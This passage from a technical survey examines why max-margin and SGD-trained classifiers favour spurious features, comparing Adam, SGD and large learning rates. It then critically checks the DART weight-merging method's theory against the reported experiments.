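The same arithmetic can favour a spurious feature over a perfect core feature. Take 100 training examples. The core feature agrees with the label in all of them but has a size of only 0.1. The spurious feature has a size of 1 and agrees with the label in 90 examples. Every example also has a private pattern of size 1, with its own weight. Let $u$ be the core weight, $v$ the spurious weight, and $p$ and $m$ the private weights of majority and minority examples. Counting each private weight as positive when it favours the correct label, the largest-margin solution minimises

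$$u^2+v^2+90p^2+10m^2\quad\text{such that}\quad 0.1u+v+p\ge1,\quad 0.1u-v+m\ge1.$$

The solution is $u=2.68$, $v=0.58$, $p=0.15$ and $m=1.31$. It gives the correct output of exactly 1 on every training example. On new examples the private weights contribute nothing, so the output is $0.27+0.58=0.85$ for a majority example and $0.27-0.58=-0.31$ for a minority example. The classifier therefore gets all new majority examples right and all new minority examples wrong. The solution's squared length is 26.8, while using only the core feature would require $u=10$, for a squared length of 100.

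The table shows how the solution changes with the data. Positive outputs are correct.

| Training data | Core weight | Spurious weight | Output on new majority example | Output on new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.68 | 0.58 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| Core feature of size 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 80 majority examples removed | 1.67 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| No private patterns | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

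The last row is a version of a puzzle from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020), which is why the largest-margin classifier would use a spurious feature that is sometimes wrong when the core feature is always right. Nagarajan and colleagues added a spurious input to handwritten digits, in a representation that a linear classifier could fit perfectly, and the largest-margin classifier used it. The more strongly the input correlated with the label in training, the lower the accuracy when they reversed the correlation. They trace such failures to two kinds of imbalance in the data, one geometric and one statistical, and prove that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature in their simple tasks when neither is present.

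*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains the preference as a bias towards memorising few examples. In its linear model, the core feature is noisy instead of small. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority group, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which noise obscures that feature, a constant fraction of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the largest-margin classifier then misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. The theorem requires a minority group of at most one example in about 2,000, but simulations with a minority of 10% showed a similar pattern.

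Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA images, giving minority examples extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit everything, that error exceeded 60%. In the linear theory, extra weight does not help such networks because the conditions that define $\hat w$ do not include example weights. Removing majority examples does change the conditions, as the third row of the table shows. A wide network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

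Test data from the same source as the training data would not reveal a reason to do any of this. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss on such data.

### Flat minima are a different matter

Another widely discussed idea is that SGD tends to reach flat minima rather than sharp ones. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly in all directions around it. This idea conflicts with a literal reading of the claim that SGD minimises the training loss alone, since a flat minimum and a sharp one can have the same loss. The two are compatible if "alone" means only that the updates don't use any measure of accuracy on new data.

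Flatness is also a different criterion from the margin. For a linear classifier, the curvature of the logistic loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(1-s_i)\,x_ix_i^{\top},$$

where $s_i$ is the factor that shrinks as example $i$ becomes well fitted. The weights enter this formula only through the outputs. In the 100-example data, the largest-margin solution and the core-only solution both give every training example an output of 1, so their loss and curvature are identical, and flatness gives no reason to choose either. Doubling the core-only weights makes that solution the flatter of the two, although its direction still has the smaller margin. The two criteria then rank the solutions in opposite orders, and here the flatter one is right about the minority group.

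The experimental evidence on flatness is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that SGD reaches flatter minima than Adam, and that flatness can fail to predict accuracy on data from a different source, or even go with lower accuracy there. The paper's own experiments mostly show SGD relying on spurious features more than Adam does, the opposite of what we would expect if flatness were what protects a network from them.

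### Adam and SGD

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Without running averages, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and the sign of its gradient sets only the direction. The weight on a weak feature can then grow as fast as the weight on a strong one.

The largest-margin result changes under Adam. For linear classifiers on separable data, Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that Adam tends to the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the 100-example data, that solution puts a weight of 0.91 on the core feature and on every private pattern, and none on the spurious feature. New examples in both groups are classified correctly, with an output of 0.09. Adam's bias therefore leads to no errors, whereas gradient descent on the same data failed on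 the whole minority group. However, this result depends on each private pattern having its own weight, and noise in real images is spread over many weights.

Vasudeva and colleagues prove a related difference between gradient descent and a sign-only version of Adam for two-layer ReLU networks. In their data, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent, but a straight one does fairly well. Gradient descent aligns all the units with the first coordinate and produces a straight boundary, while sign-only Adam aligns some of the units with the diagonals and produces a bent one. The proofs assume unlimited data and a linear loss. In simulations with the usual loss and a finite training set, the bent boundary improved accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

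The differences were larger in most of their tests with spurious features. The two-part images in the table, like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, show a digit above a car or truck. The digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The staircase data are a version of Qiu and colleagues' data, with a core feature that depends on eight inputs and a spurious feature that depends on one.

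| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch: accuracy after swapping the colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Two-part images: worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same, with the top half blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Staircase data: core feature recovered from the last layer (correlation) | 0.51 | 0.87 |
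| Staircase data: spurious feature recovered from the last layer (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA: worst-group accuracy | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences): worst-group accuracy | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments: worst-group accuracy | 43.7% | 69.6% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also 11 points worse on average across the groups, so it may simply have trained poorly there.

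In the staircase runs, the network learned the spurious feature early with both Adam and SGD. Adam did better because the network soon unlearned most of that feature as it learned the core one. With SGD, the network kept the spurious feature and learned the core feature only partly.

These results conflict with the experiment of Pezeshki and colleagues, in which Adam did not help, and neither study resolves the conflict. One difference is that a single coordinate separated the classes perfectly in Pezeshki's task, while the clusters of Vasudeva and colleagues overlapped. This difference cannot fully explain the conflict, because the coloured patch also separated its training digits perfectly and Adam still did better.

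### Large learning rates

The learning rate, or step size, complicates the comparison with Adam. For the two-part images, Vasudeva and colleagues trained with SGD at an initial rate of 0.001 and don't report trying others. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that such a low rate can be a poor choice for SGD.

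They trained several kinds of network to 100% training accuracy with no penalty on the weights. Each run used a constant learning rate, and they tested rates up to the point where training broke down. In the test sets, the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label. Higher learning rates generally gave higher test accuracy. For an 18-layer network on coloured digits, where 2.5% of the training examples formed the minority group, accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25. On a ten-class version of the two-part images, it ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%. However, a simple fully connected network stayed at about 35% on the two-part images at every learning rate.

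Barsbey and colleagues' explanation starts early in training, when the network relies on the spurious feature. A high learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on the minority group. Suppose a two-class network follows the spurious feature and 2.5% of the examples are in the minority. Those examples supply 6.5% of the sum of the gradient factors $s_i$ when outputs have size 1, and 79% when outputs have size 5. The resulting large updates disrupt the units that detect the spurious feature. At a low learning rate, they argue, the network can keep those units and memorise the minority examples.

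In support of this, test accuracy closely tracked the largest share of the loss that minority examples reached during training. In one run on coloured digits at a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the digit after about ten steps still did so at the end, while many that responded mainly to colour had changed. This evidence is correlational. It is also in some tension with spectral decoupling, which improves accuracy on the minority group by keeping outputs small. Both may help the network learn the core feature, since small outputs preserve the gradients of majority examples and large wrong outputs amplify those of minority examples.

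The largest-margin account does not fully explain the effect of the learning rate either. In the linear theorem, every sufficiently small step size gives the same final direction, so the effect must come from the nonlinear network or from stopping early. Barsbey and colleagues tested an earlier suggestion that high rates help by making the margins of different examples more equal, but in two datasets the losses of the majority and minority groups were closer at low rates.

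Flatness may explain part of the benefit of high learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues report initial evidence that the wide minima found at high learning rates are associated with greater use of core features. They also tried a method that searches for flat minima directly. At its best setting, this method nearly matched the best learning rate on coloured digits (91.0% against 92.2%) but did much worse on the two-part images (34.1% against 47.5%).

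The two 2025 studies therefore reach different conclusions about what SGD does by default. Vasudeva and colleagues attribute a strong reliance on simple features to SGD itself, while Barsbey and colleagues find that this reliance varies widely with the learning rate, and that a higher rate helps Adam too. The low learning rate may explain much of SGD's poor result on the two-part images. It cannot explain the staircase result, because Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the rate for each optimiser there and Adam still recovered more of the core feature.

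The high learning rate may be needed only at the start. When Barsbey and colleagues trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.1 before lowering it to 0.001 gave almost all of the benefit. This early phase complicates merging, since Jain and colleagues observe that high learning rates undo early merges.

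## The argument that merging during training delays noise

Jain and colleagues calculate how merging changes the learning times given by Shen and colleagues. They conclude that merging models partway through training delays the learning of noise by a large factor.

### The DART algorithm

DART has four steps:

1. Train one model for a number of epochs on a mixture of augmentations, picking one at random for each image.
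2. Copy the model into $m$ branches and train each branch for $\lambda$ epochs on its own augmentation or its own mix of data sources.
3. Average the weights of the branches.
4. Restart every branch from the average and return to step 2, until the planned number of epochs is over.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, training lasts 600 epochs and splits into three branches after 300. One branch uses AutoAugment, which applies combinations of distortions and colour changes. Another uses Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, and the third uses Cutmix, which pastes in a piece of another image. The branches merge six times, once every 50 epochs. Each branch trains on a dataset a third of the original size, so the three together need about as much computation as one ordinary model. The learning rate falls smoothly from 0.1 towards zero and has halved by the time the branches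 separate.

A second version is for data from several sources, such as photographs, sketches and clip art, where the test images come from a source missing from the training data. A model already trained on ImageNet replaces step 1. Most of these experiments use four branches, which merge every 1,000 steps. One branch gets equal amounts of data from every source, and each of the other three gets half its data from one favoured source. Jain and colleagues found that this worked better than giving each branch a single source, because the sources differ so much.

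Merging during training is older than DART. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced federated averaging, in which many devices train on their own data and a server repeatedly averages their weights. The paper tested a single merge of two small digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The merged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either original model when both started from the same random weights, but it was bad when they started from different ones. Larger networks usually also need a period of shared training, which DART provides in step 1.

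A related method, Local SGD, was designed to reduce communication between processors. Each processor trains its own copy of the model for $H$ steps, drawing from a shared training set, before the copies merge. DART differs mainly in deliberately giving its branches different data.

### Three propositions

The proofs use the model of Shen and colleagues with blank background patches. Branch $j$ trains on the $n$ original examples after a transformation $\mathcal T_j$, which turns each core feature into another one. Jain and colleagues assume that each trained branch is a sum of the features it has learned and the noise patterns it has memorised. The merged model is then

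$$w=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{k\text{ learned by }j}v_k+\sum_{i\text{ memorised by }j}y_i\,\xi_i^{(j)}\Big),$$

where $\xi_i^{(j)}$ is the noise pattern of example $i$ as branch $j$ sees it.

**Proposition 1** concerns core features when there are as many branches as features, $m=K$. The merged model's overlap with a feature grows at the average of the rates in the branches. Across the $K$ branches, the transformations give the feature each of the original frequencies once, and these add up to 1. The average frequency is therefore $1/K$, and the learning time is

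$$T_{\text{feature}}=\frac{K}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}}.$$

In the earlier example with ten features and $\sigma_0=0.01$, that is 1,000 steps for every feature.

With fewer branches than features, the benefit is uneven. A corollary shows that the time to learn a feature is $m$ divided by the product of $\sigma_0^{q-2}$ and the feature's total frequency across the branches. With three branches, only three of the ten features are common in any branch, and these take about 300 steps to learn. The other seven take 100,000 steps, as in ordinary training.

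**Proposition 2** concerns noise when the branches merge once, at the end. Jain and colleagues assume that different branches memorise independent noise. Only one branch then pushes the merged model towards a given noise pattern, so the overlap grows at $1/m$ of the rate in that branch. They conclude that learning takes $m$ times as long:

$$T_{\text{noise}}=\frac{nm}{\sigma_0^{\,q-2}\sigma^{q}}.$$

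**Proposition 3** adds a merge at time $T$, when the branches are close to convergence. The proof treats the noise part of the merged weights as a random vector whose coordinates have standard deviation $\sigma/(m\sqrt d)$. Its overlap with a noise pattern of length $\sigma$ is then about

$$h(T)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m\sqrt d}.$$

From this starting point, the proof applies the ordinary growth equation for noise, $h'=(\sigma^2/n)\,h^{q-1}$, and obtains

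$$T_{\text{noise}}=T+\frac{n\,m^{q-2}\,d^{(q-2)/2}}{\sigma^{2q-2}}.$$

The table gives the results for $q=3$, $m=3$, $n=1000$, $\sigma=2$, $\sigma_0=0.01$ and $d=10^8$, again with constants dropped.

| Training | Overlap with the noise pattern at the start or restart | Steps until the model learns the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02 | 12,500 |
| One merge at the end (Proposition 2) | 0.02 | 37,500 |
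| A merge at time $T$ (Proposition 3) | 0.00013 | $T$ + 1,875,000 |

An intermediate merge therefore appears to delay noise by a factor of 50 compared with a final merge. Jain and colleagues' lower bound on this factor, $n\sigma_0/\sigma$, is 5 here. They assume that the features have converged by time $T$, so that the merge does not affect them.

One step in the third proof needs correcting even if all the proof's assumptions hold. The average of $m$ independent vectors of equal length is shorter than each vector by a factor of $\sqrt m$, not $m$. With this correction, the extra delay in the example would be about 1.1 million steps if each branch contributes one noise pattern. The correction is small compared with the problems below. The checks that follow are not in the paper, but they use only its equations and those of Shen and colleagues.

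### A final merge compared with training on all the data

When $m=K$, the first two propositions give the same times that Shen and colleagues derived for a single model trained on all $nK$ augmented examples. For noise, the match holds for any number of branches, because their combined data contain $nm$ examples. By these formulas, training separate branches and merging them at the end delays noise no more than pooling their data would. Only Proposition 3 includes a benefit from intermediate aggregation itself.

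Even the factor $m$ in Proposition 2 does not follow for branches that train separately. In the proof, the growth rate of the merged overlap depends on the overlap in the branch that sees the pattern. If that branch's overlap grows $m$ times as fast as the merged overlap, it also stays $m$ times as large, apart from the small starting value. The merged overlap therefore reaches 1 when the branch's overlap reaches $m$.

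In the example, the branch reaches an overlap of 1 after about 12,500 steps. Growing from 1 to 3 takes only about 1,400 more, even with the shrinking gradient, because the slow part of the growth is over. The total is about 14,000 steps, well short of 37,500. A final merge still weakens memorised noise. It lowers the overlap from 1 to a third, which reduces what a noise pattern adds to the output from 0.33 to 0.012.

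The factor $m$ is correct if the branches merge after every step, which amounts to ordinary training on the pooled data.

### Noise that a branch has already memorised

Setting $m=1$ tests Proposition 3. Merging a single branch with itself changes nothing, but the formula still predicts that the noise will take another 625,000 steps to learn, which is 50 times the learning time in ordinary training. Most of the predicted delay therefore comes from the tiny overlap that the proof assigns to the model at time $T$, rather than from merging.

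The value $\sigma^2/(m\sqrt d)$ is the overlap between a noise pattern and merged weights that are independent of it. It is small because two random vectors in $10^8$ dimensions are almost perpendicular. But the branches are close to convergence at time $T$, so they have already memorised some noise. If one branch has an overlap of 1 with a pattern and the others have almost none, the merged model has an overlap of about $1/m$. With three branches, the overlap is about a third, which is about 2,500 times the value in the proof.

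After the restart, the branch that sees this pattern does not have far to go. Keeping the factor of one half that the learning times above leave out, the growth equation for $q=3$ is

$$h'=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\,h^2,$$

so going from $1/m$ to 1 takes $2(m-1)n/\sigma^2$ steps. That is 1,000 steps in the example, compared with about 24,500 from the original random weights on the same count. The merge has weakened the memorised pattern, but the branch relearns it in about 4% of the time.

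Whether the independence assumption is reasonable depends on the augmentation. In the mathematical model, each branch uses one fixed transformation, so it trains on the same noise before and after a merge. Real augmentations are random and change between epochs, which makes independence more plausible, but they still leave much of an image's noise in place. Cutout, for example, changes nothing outside the square it masks.

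If augmentation did replace the noise completely in every epoch, an unmerged model's memorised patterns would also be almost perpendicular to the new noise. The factor of $\sqrt d$ would then come from the fresh noise, and ordinary training on the same augmentations would benefit from it too.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails when one averages the weights of a single model at different points in its training, because those models are too close together. The branches of DART are further apart, but they share the first 300 epochs and every earlier merge. Noise memorised in those periods is common to all the branches, so merging does not dilute it.

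### The random starting weights

The proof also drops the random starting weights. Jain and colleagues write each weight vector as a sum of parts from the features, the noise patterns and the random start, and leave out the last because they say it plays no role in convergence. However, the starting weights overlap with any noise pattern by about $\sigma_0\sigma$. This overlap produces the $\sigma_0$ in Proposition 2, but Proposition 3 leaves it out.

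All the branches inherit the same random starting weights, so averaging leaves the contribution of those weights unchanged. In the example, the overlap between the starting weights and a completely new noise pattern is 0.02, which is 150 times the value that Proposition 3 uses. Learning the pattern from an overlap of 0.02 takes the usual 12,500 steps. A merge can therefore restart the learning of a new pattern, so that it is learned at step $T+12{,}500$, but it cannot delay this to step $T+1{,}875{,}000$.

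The starting weights dominate the overlap with new noise wherever the theorems of Shen and colleagues apply, not just in this example. Those theorems limit $nK$, $\sigma^q$ and $\sigma_0\sigma$, and together these limits imply that $\sigma_0\sigma$ is far larger than $\sigma^2/(m\sqrt d)$.

Weight decay could remove this objection. It shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so the random starting weights fade while the gradient maintains the useful patterns. The mathematical model omits weight decay, but the CIFAR experiments use it, with a coefficient of 0.0005. At a typical batch size of 128 and the learning rates given in the paper, the first 300 epochs would shrink the starting weights to below 1% of their original size. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next step, would shrink them much further.

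But weight decay also changes how noise grows. For $q=3$ and a decay coefficient $\mu$, the equation becomes

$$h'=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\,h^2-\mu h,$$

so an overlap below $2n\mu/\sigma^2$ shrinks and one above it grows. If weight decay is weak enough for noise to grow from its starting overlap of 0.02, it is also too weak to stop noise from regrowing from a third. Merging would have to push the overlap below 0.02 for weight decay to erase the pattern, and that would take more than 50 branches. If weight decay is stronger, the network does not memorise the noise in the first place, with or without merging.

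Small batches strengthen this effect. Training pushes the model towards an example's noise only when that example is in the batch, while weight decay acts at every step. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for the Adam optimiser with enough batches per epoch, this keeps the model's overlap with noise close to its starting size throughout the first stage of training. The result concerns a single model, so small batches can delay noise without merging.

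### What a restart can do

A weaker version of the argument passes these checks. Suppose only one of three branches has learned a certain core feature, perhaps because its augmentation made that feature common, and that branch has also memorised some noise. The first merge cuts the overlap with each to a third. Jain and colleagues leave out this loss for features, although their formula for the merged weights multiplies both sums by $1/m$.

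The feature and the noise then regrow at different speeds. For $q=3$, a core feature with frequency $\rho_k$ in a branch's data takes $2(m-1)/\rho_k$ steps to return to an overlap of 1.

| Pattern, starting from an overlap of a third | Steps to regrow |
|---|---|
| Core feature in 99.1% of examples | 4 |
| Core feature in 10% of examples | 40 |
| Core feature in 1% of examples | 400 |
| Noise in one example | 1,000 |
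| Core feature in one example out of 1,000 | 4,000 |

Once a feature has regrown, the examples that contain it produce smaller gradients, so their noise returns more slowly. Each restart therefore favours sufficiently common features.

After a merge, the feature regrows before the noise if $\rho_k$ is above $\sigma^2/n$, while training from random weights requires it to be above $\sigma^q/n$. The cutoff differs because large noise starts ordinary training with a bigger overlap than the feature, and the merge removes this head start by reducing both overlaps to the same value. In the example, the cutoff falls from eight photographs to four. The benefit can be larger with stronger noise, and at $\sigma=5$ the cutoff would fall from 125 to 25.

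The advantage shrinks at later merges because, after the first merge, every branch restarts with a third of the memorised noise. The branches that do not see the pattern keep that third, so the next merge reduces only what the branch that does see it has added since the restart. If that branch brings its overlap back to 1 before every merge, the merged model's overlap rises from 0.33 after the first merge to 0.56 after the second and 0.70 after the third. The branches therefore have to merge again before the noise returns.

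It is hard to say whether DART's 50-epoch interval is short enough. Attri and Guth's wider network needed only about 36 epochs to memorise 50,000 randomly labelled images from scratch, which suggests 50 epochs could be too long. But augmentation would slow memorisation in DART, and the networks are different.

If the branches merge so often that they barely separate, the merged model's overlap with a pattern grows at the average of the branches' rates. A feature equally common in every branch's data is still learned at full speed. Noise present in the data of only one of the three branches is learned at a third of its usual speed, so the model's overlap with it takes 3,000 steps instead of 1,000 to return from a third to 1.

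*Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) derives the same kind of averaging for features over many rounds of training and merging. In its lower bound, the merged model's overlap with a feature grows each round in proportion to the share of branches that have the feature. A feature in only one branch still accumulates, but more slowly.

### A theorem about repeated merging

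*Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves results for repeated merging without assuming that the merged weights are independent of the noise. Its model has the same two kinds of patch but uses a standard ReLU activation. Each of the $m$ branches has its own $n$ examples, all with the same core feature. The core feature may differ between branches, and $\chi$ is the number of branches that share a given one.

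At the end of early training, before the gradients shrink, the merged model's overlap with the feature is of order $n\chi\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, compared with $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ for a branch that never merges. The noise overlaps reach a constant size in both cases, but take about $m$ times as long with merging. As explained above, this is because branches with the same feature reinforce each other, while averaging shrinks their independent noise.

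In the notation used here, the merged model's test error is small when

$$\frac{n\,\chi^2\,d}{m\,\sigma^4}$$

is large enough. For a branch that trains alone, the corresponding quantity is $nd/\sigma^4$. Merging therefore helps if $\chi^2$ is greater than $m$. With 20 branches, at least five have to share the feature. If none of them share it, the condition is 20 times harder to meet than without merging, and Huang and colleagues note that repeated merging then does worse than training alone.

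When all the branches share the feature, $\chi=m$ and the quantity becomes $nmd/\sigma^4$. The theorem gives the same value for a single branch with all $nm$ examples, so the proven advantage is the same as that of having more data. Huang and colleagues compare merging only with separate training, which is reasonable when devices cannot share their data. In their simulation of this case, 20 branches with 100 examples each did much better on test data after repeated merging than a branch that trained alone, but the merged model had drawn on all 2,000 examples. DART's developers could pool the data, so their method has to beat a model trained on all of it.

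### Why wait between merges?

In the model of Shen and colleagues, pooled training limits noise better than occasional merging. After 24,500 steps, again keeping the factor of one half, a separate branch has fully memorised its noise, and merging it with two others leaves an overlap of a third. A single model trained on the pooled data for the same number of steps, with the same total computation, has an overlap of 0.03. Noise grows faster as its overlap increases, so training a branch alone gives the noise time to reach the stage where it grows quickly. Separate training also speeds up a feature that is common in only one branch, for the same reason, but in this model there is no reason to expect that waiting between merges would suppress noise by itself.

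According to Bao, Crawshaw and Liu (2024), in *Provable Benefits of Local Steps in Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that Local SGD needs no fewer iterations than mini-batch SGD when data differ between branches. Bao and colleagues argue that local steps do provably help when one analyzes how neural networks learn features, so whether they help may depend on the details of the model.

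*Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the benefit of merging based on how the weights drift, rather than on memorised noise. Near a minimum, the average gradient is almost zero, but the gradients of random batches still move the weights. Part of this movement is a slow drift along the connected region of low-loss solutions, which can lead towards flatter ones. Gu and colleagues prove that, for small learning rates, taking more steps between merges strengthens the drift without increasing the random movement around it. They hypothesise that the stronger drift improves accuracy on new data.

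The effect requires a small learning rate and long training. In experiments at the best learning rate for ordinary SGD, merging every 750 steps improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.1 percentage points, and merging every 26 steps improved it on ImageNet by 0.3 points. The improvement disappeared at large learning rates, and Local SGD did worse than SGD in the first few epochs. All the branches used the same training set, so the benefit did not depend on giving them different data.

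These conditions fit DART's schedule, which delays merging until the learning rate has fallen, and Jain and colleagues' observation that training at a high learning rate undoes early merges. Neither follows from the theory of delayed noise, in which the learning rate only sets how much progress each step makes. An improvement in DART's test accuracy would therefore not be enough to show that merging had delayed noise.

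### Spurious features

Jain and colleagues treat a spurious feature as a mixture of core feature and noise. They say that its learning time therefore follows from their results, but they do not derive it. The general learning-time formula suggests that the core and noise parts would behave very differently.

The grass in the cow photographs has some properties that all the photographs share, such as its green colour, and others that are specific to one photograph, such as the position of each blade. The shared part behaves like a feature. If it has half the strength of the full spurious feature considered earlier, it takes eight times as long to learn, about 1,800 steps instead of 220, which is still far fewer than the 12,500 steps for noise. Merging can dilute what a branch has memorised about individual blades, but it does not stop the model from using green as a sign of a cow.

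If every branch has the same overlap $g$ with the shared part, then so does the merged model:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}g=g.$$

The merge has not reduced the spurious feature here, so the restart gives the core feature no advantage. This case is likely in DART, because the branches separate only after 300 epochs.

An augmentation that removes the grass from one branch's images helps only a little. Suppose this branch has no overlap with grass at the first merge and the other two have an overlap of 1, so the merged overlap is two thirds. With the gap of 0.45 between cow and non-cow photographs, the other two branches return to an overlap of 1 in about two steps. The branch without grass stays at two thirds because nothing in its data pushes the overlap down, so the next merge raises the merged overlap to 0.89.

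A spurious feature that occurs in only one branch's data starts lower, at a third, but it can regrow in about nine steps in that branch and then spread to the merged model over several merges. It regrows faster than the core feature in the table that appears in 10% of examples, so under the restart argument it has the same advantage as common core features. DART's version for several data sources also makes a spurious feature less likely to be confined to one branch, because each specialised branch still gets half of its data from the other sources.

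The outcome changes if the feature predicts the opposite label in some branches. One branch might train on photographs from farms, where cows stand on grass, and another on photographs from a dry region, where cows stand on sand and the grassy places have no cows. Training then raises the overlap with grass in the first branch and lowers it in the second. With frequent merges, the merged model follows the average of the two, as a single model would if it trained on both sets of photographs together.

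## What experiments on repeated merging show

In theory, merging weakens what a single branch has memorised and preserves what the branches share. Experiments show that repeated merging can improve accuracy, but most measure little else. The improvement could therefore come from less memorised noise, a flatter minimum, a better-timed learning rate or the benefits of an ensemble.

### DART's results in 2023

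Jain and colleagues tested DART on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10, a large image network, and compared it with a single model trained on a random mixture of the same three augmentations. DART raised test accuracy from 85.57% to 86.46% on CIFAR-100 and from 97.69% to 97.96% on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. The comparison was fairly strict, because the branches together used only as much compute as one model and the baseline was the best of runs with 200, 400 and 600 epochs. On ImageNet, the gain was only 0.14 percentage points when the branches used different augmentations and 0.41 points when they all used the same one.

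The theory assumes that the branches memorise independent noise because their augmentations differ. To see how much the differences matter, Jain and colleagues also gave all three branches the same mixture of augmentations. CIFAR-100 accuracy was then 86.13%, so almost two thirds of the gain remained. The random order of the examples seems to make the branches different enough for merging to help.

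The second set of experiments used five collections of images from several sources. Jain and colleagues trained on some of the sources and measured accuracy on one left out of training. They compared DART with plain training on the pooled sources and with SWAD, which averages the weights from many steps of a single run, chosen using the loss on held-out data.

| Accuracy on the unseen source (%) | Plain training | DART | SWAD | DART with SWAD |
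|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 71.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

DART improved on plain training on all five collections, but SWAD alone did better than DART alone on every one. Their gains also overlap, since DART added 2.8 points to plain training and SWAD added 3.6, but the two together added only 4.6. On OfficeHome, Jain and colleagues combined each method with ten different training setups. DART did better in five and SWAD in the other five.

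TerraIncognita comes closest to a test of spurious features. It consists of camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues. Other things besides the scenery change between locations, so the higher accuracy does not prove that the network relied less on scenery. None of the experiments has a labelled spurious feature and a minority group, so they provide no worst-group accuracy to compare with the results on Waterbirds or CelebA.

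### Changing the merging schedule

The best evidence that DART delays the learning of noisy features comes from the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time. When Jain and colleagues trained for longer on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the mixed-augmentation baseline started to fall after 300 epochs, while DART's accuracy kept rising or stayed about the same. They attribute the difference to DART's slower learning of noisy and spurious features.

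Part of the difference may come from how epochs are counted. Each branch trains on a third of the data, so its weights receive about as many updates in a 600-epoch DART run as in 400 ordinary epochs. The comparison is fair in the amount of computing used, but it gives each branch less time to overfit.

DART had also fitted its training data by the end. On CIFAR-100 with simple augmentations, its average training loss was 0.0022, against 0.0028 for ordinary training. A loss of 0.0022 means the network typically gives the correct label a probability of about 99.8%. With the same augmentations, DART still misclassified nearly 18% of the test images, so it must have fitted many training images using patterns that do not carry over to new ones, which merging may have delayed but did not prevent.

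Accuracy hardly changed for intervals between merges of 10 to 80 epochs. With longer intervals, the branches drifted too far apart. In one test, Jain and colleagues trained a single model for 50 epochs, split it into branches, kept the learning rate at 0.1 and merged once. The merged model's accuracy was lower the later they merged, and it was 0% by epoch 500. On OfficeHome, leaving out the intermediate merges also caused a sharp drop in accuracy. Intermediate merging is therefore useful even if it has no effect on noise, because it keeps the branches close enough for the final merge to work.

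More branches gave higher accuracy, which Jain and colleagues say is because merging averages out independent noise. But the final merge may simply give some of the benefit of an ensemble. In a run without a moving average of the weights, the three final branches scored 85.65%, 85.75% and 85.51%, and merging them with equal weights gave a model that scored 86.24%. The baseline, a mixed-augmentation model also without a moving average, scored 85.54%. The branches were about level with the baseline until the last merge, which added 0.6 points.

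The earlier merges may still have helped. Each branch had just spent 50 epochs on a single augmentation, and models trained on only one of these augmentations throughout scored 82.0% to 83.9%. But if the first five merges had greatly reduced memorised noise, the branches would probably be further ahead of the baseline.

### Why early merges are lost

When Jain and colleagues merged every 50 epochs from the beginning of training, the first merged models were poor because the branches had not yet reached a common low-loss region. Somewhat later merges improved accuracy, but the improvement disappeared when training resumed at a high learning rate. Improvements from merges in the second half of training lasted. Starting the merges at epoch 300 instead of at the beginning raised final accuracy by 0.22 points.

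Jain and colleagues attribute the lost improvements to SGD's bias towards solutions that minimise the training loss alone. The randomness of SGD is enough to produce the same pattern. Take a single weight $x$ with loss $\frac12hx^2$, and suppose that random batches add an independent error with variance $s^2$ to each gradient. The weight never settles at zero. For a small learning rate $\eta$, it keeps varying around zero with variance

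$$V\approx\frac{\eta s^2}{2h}.$$

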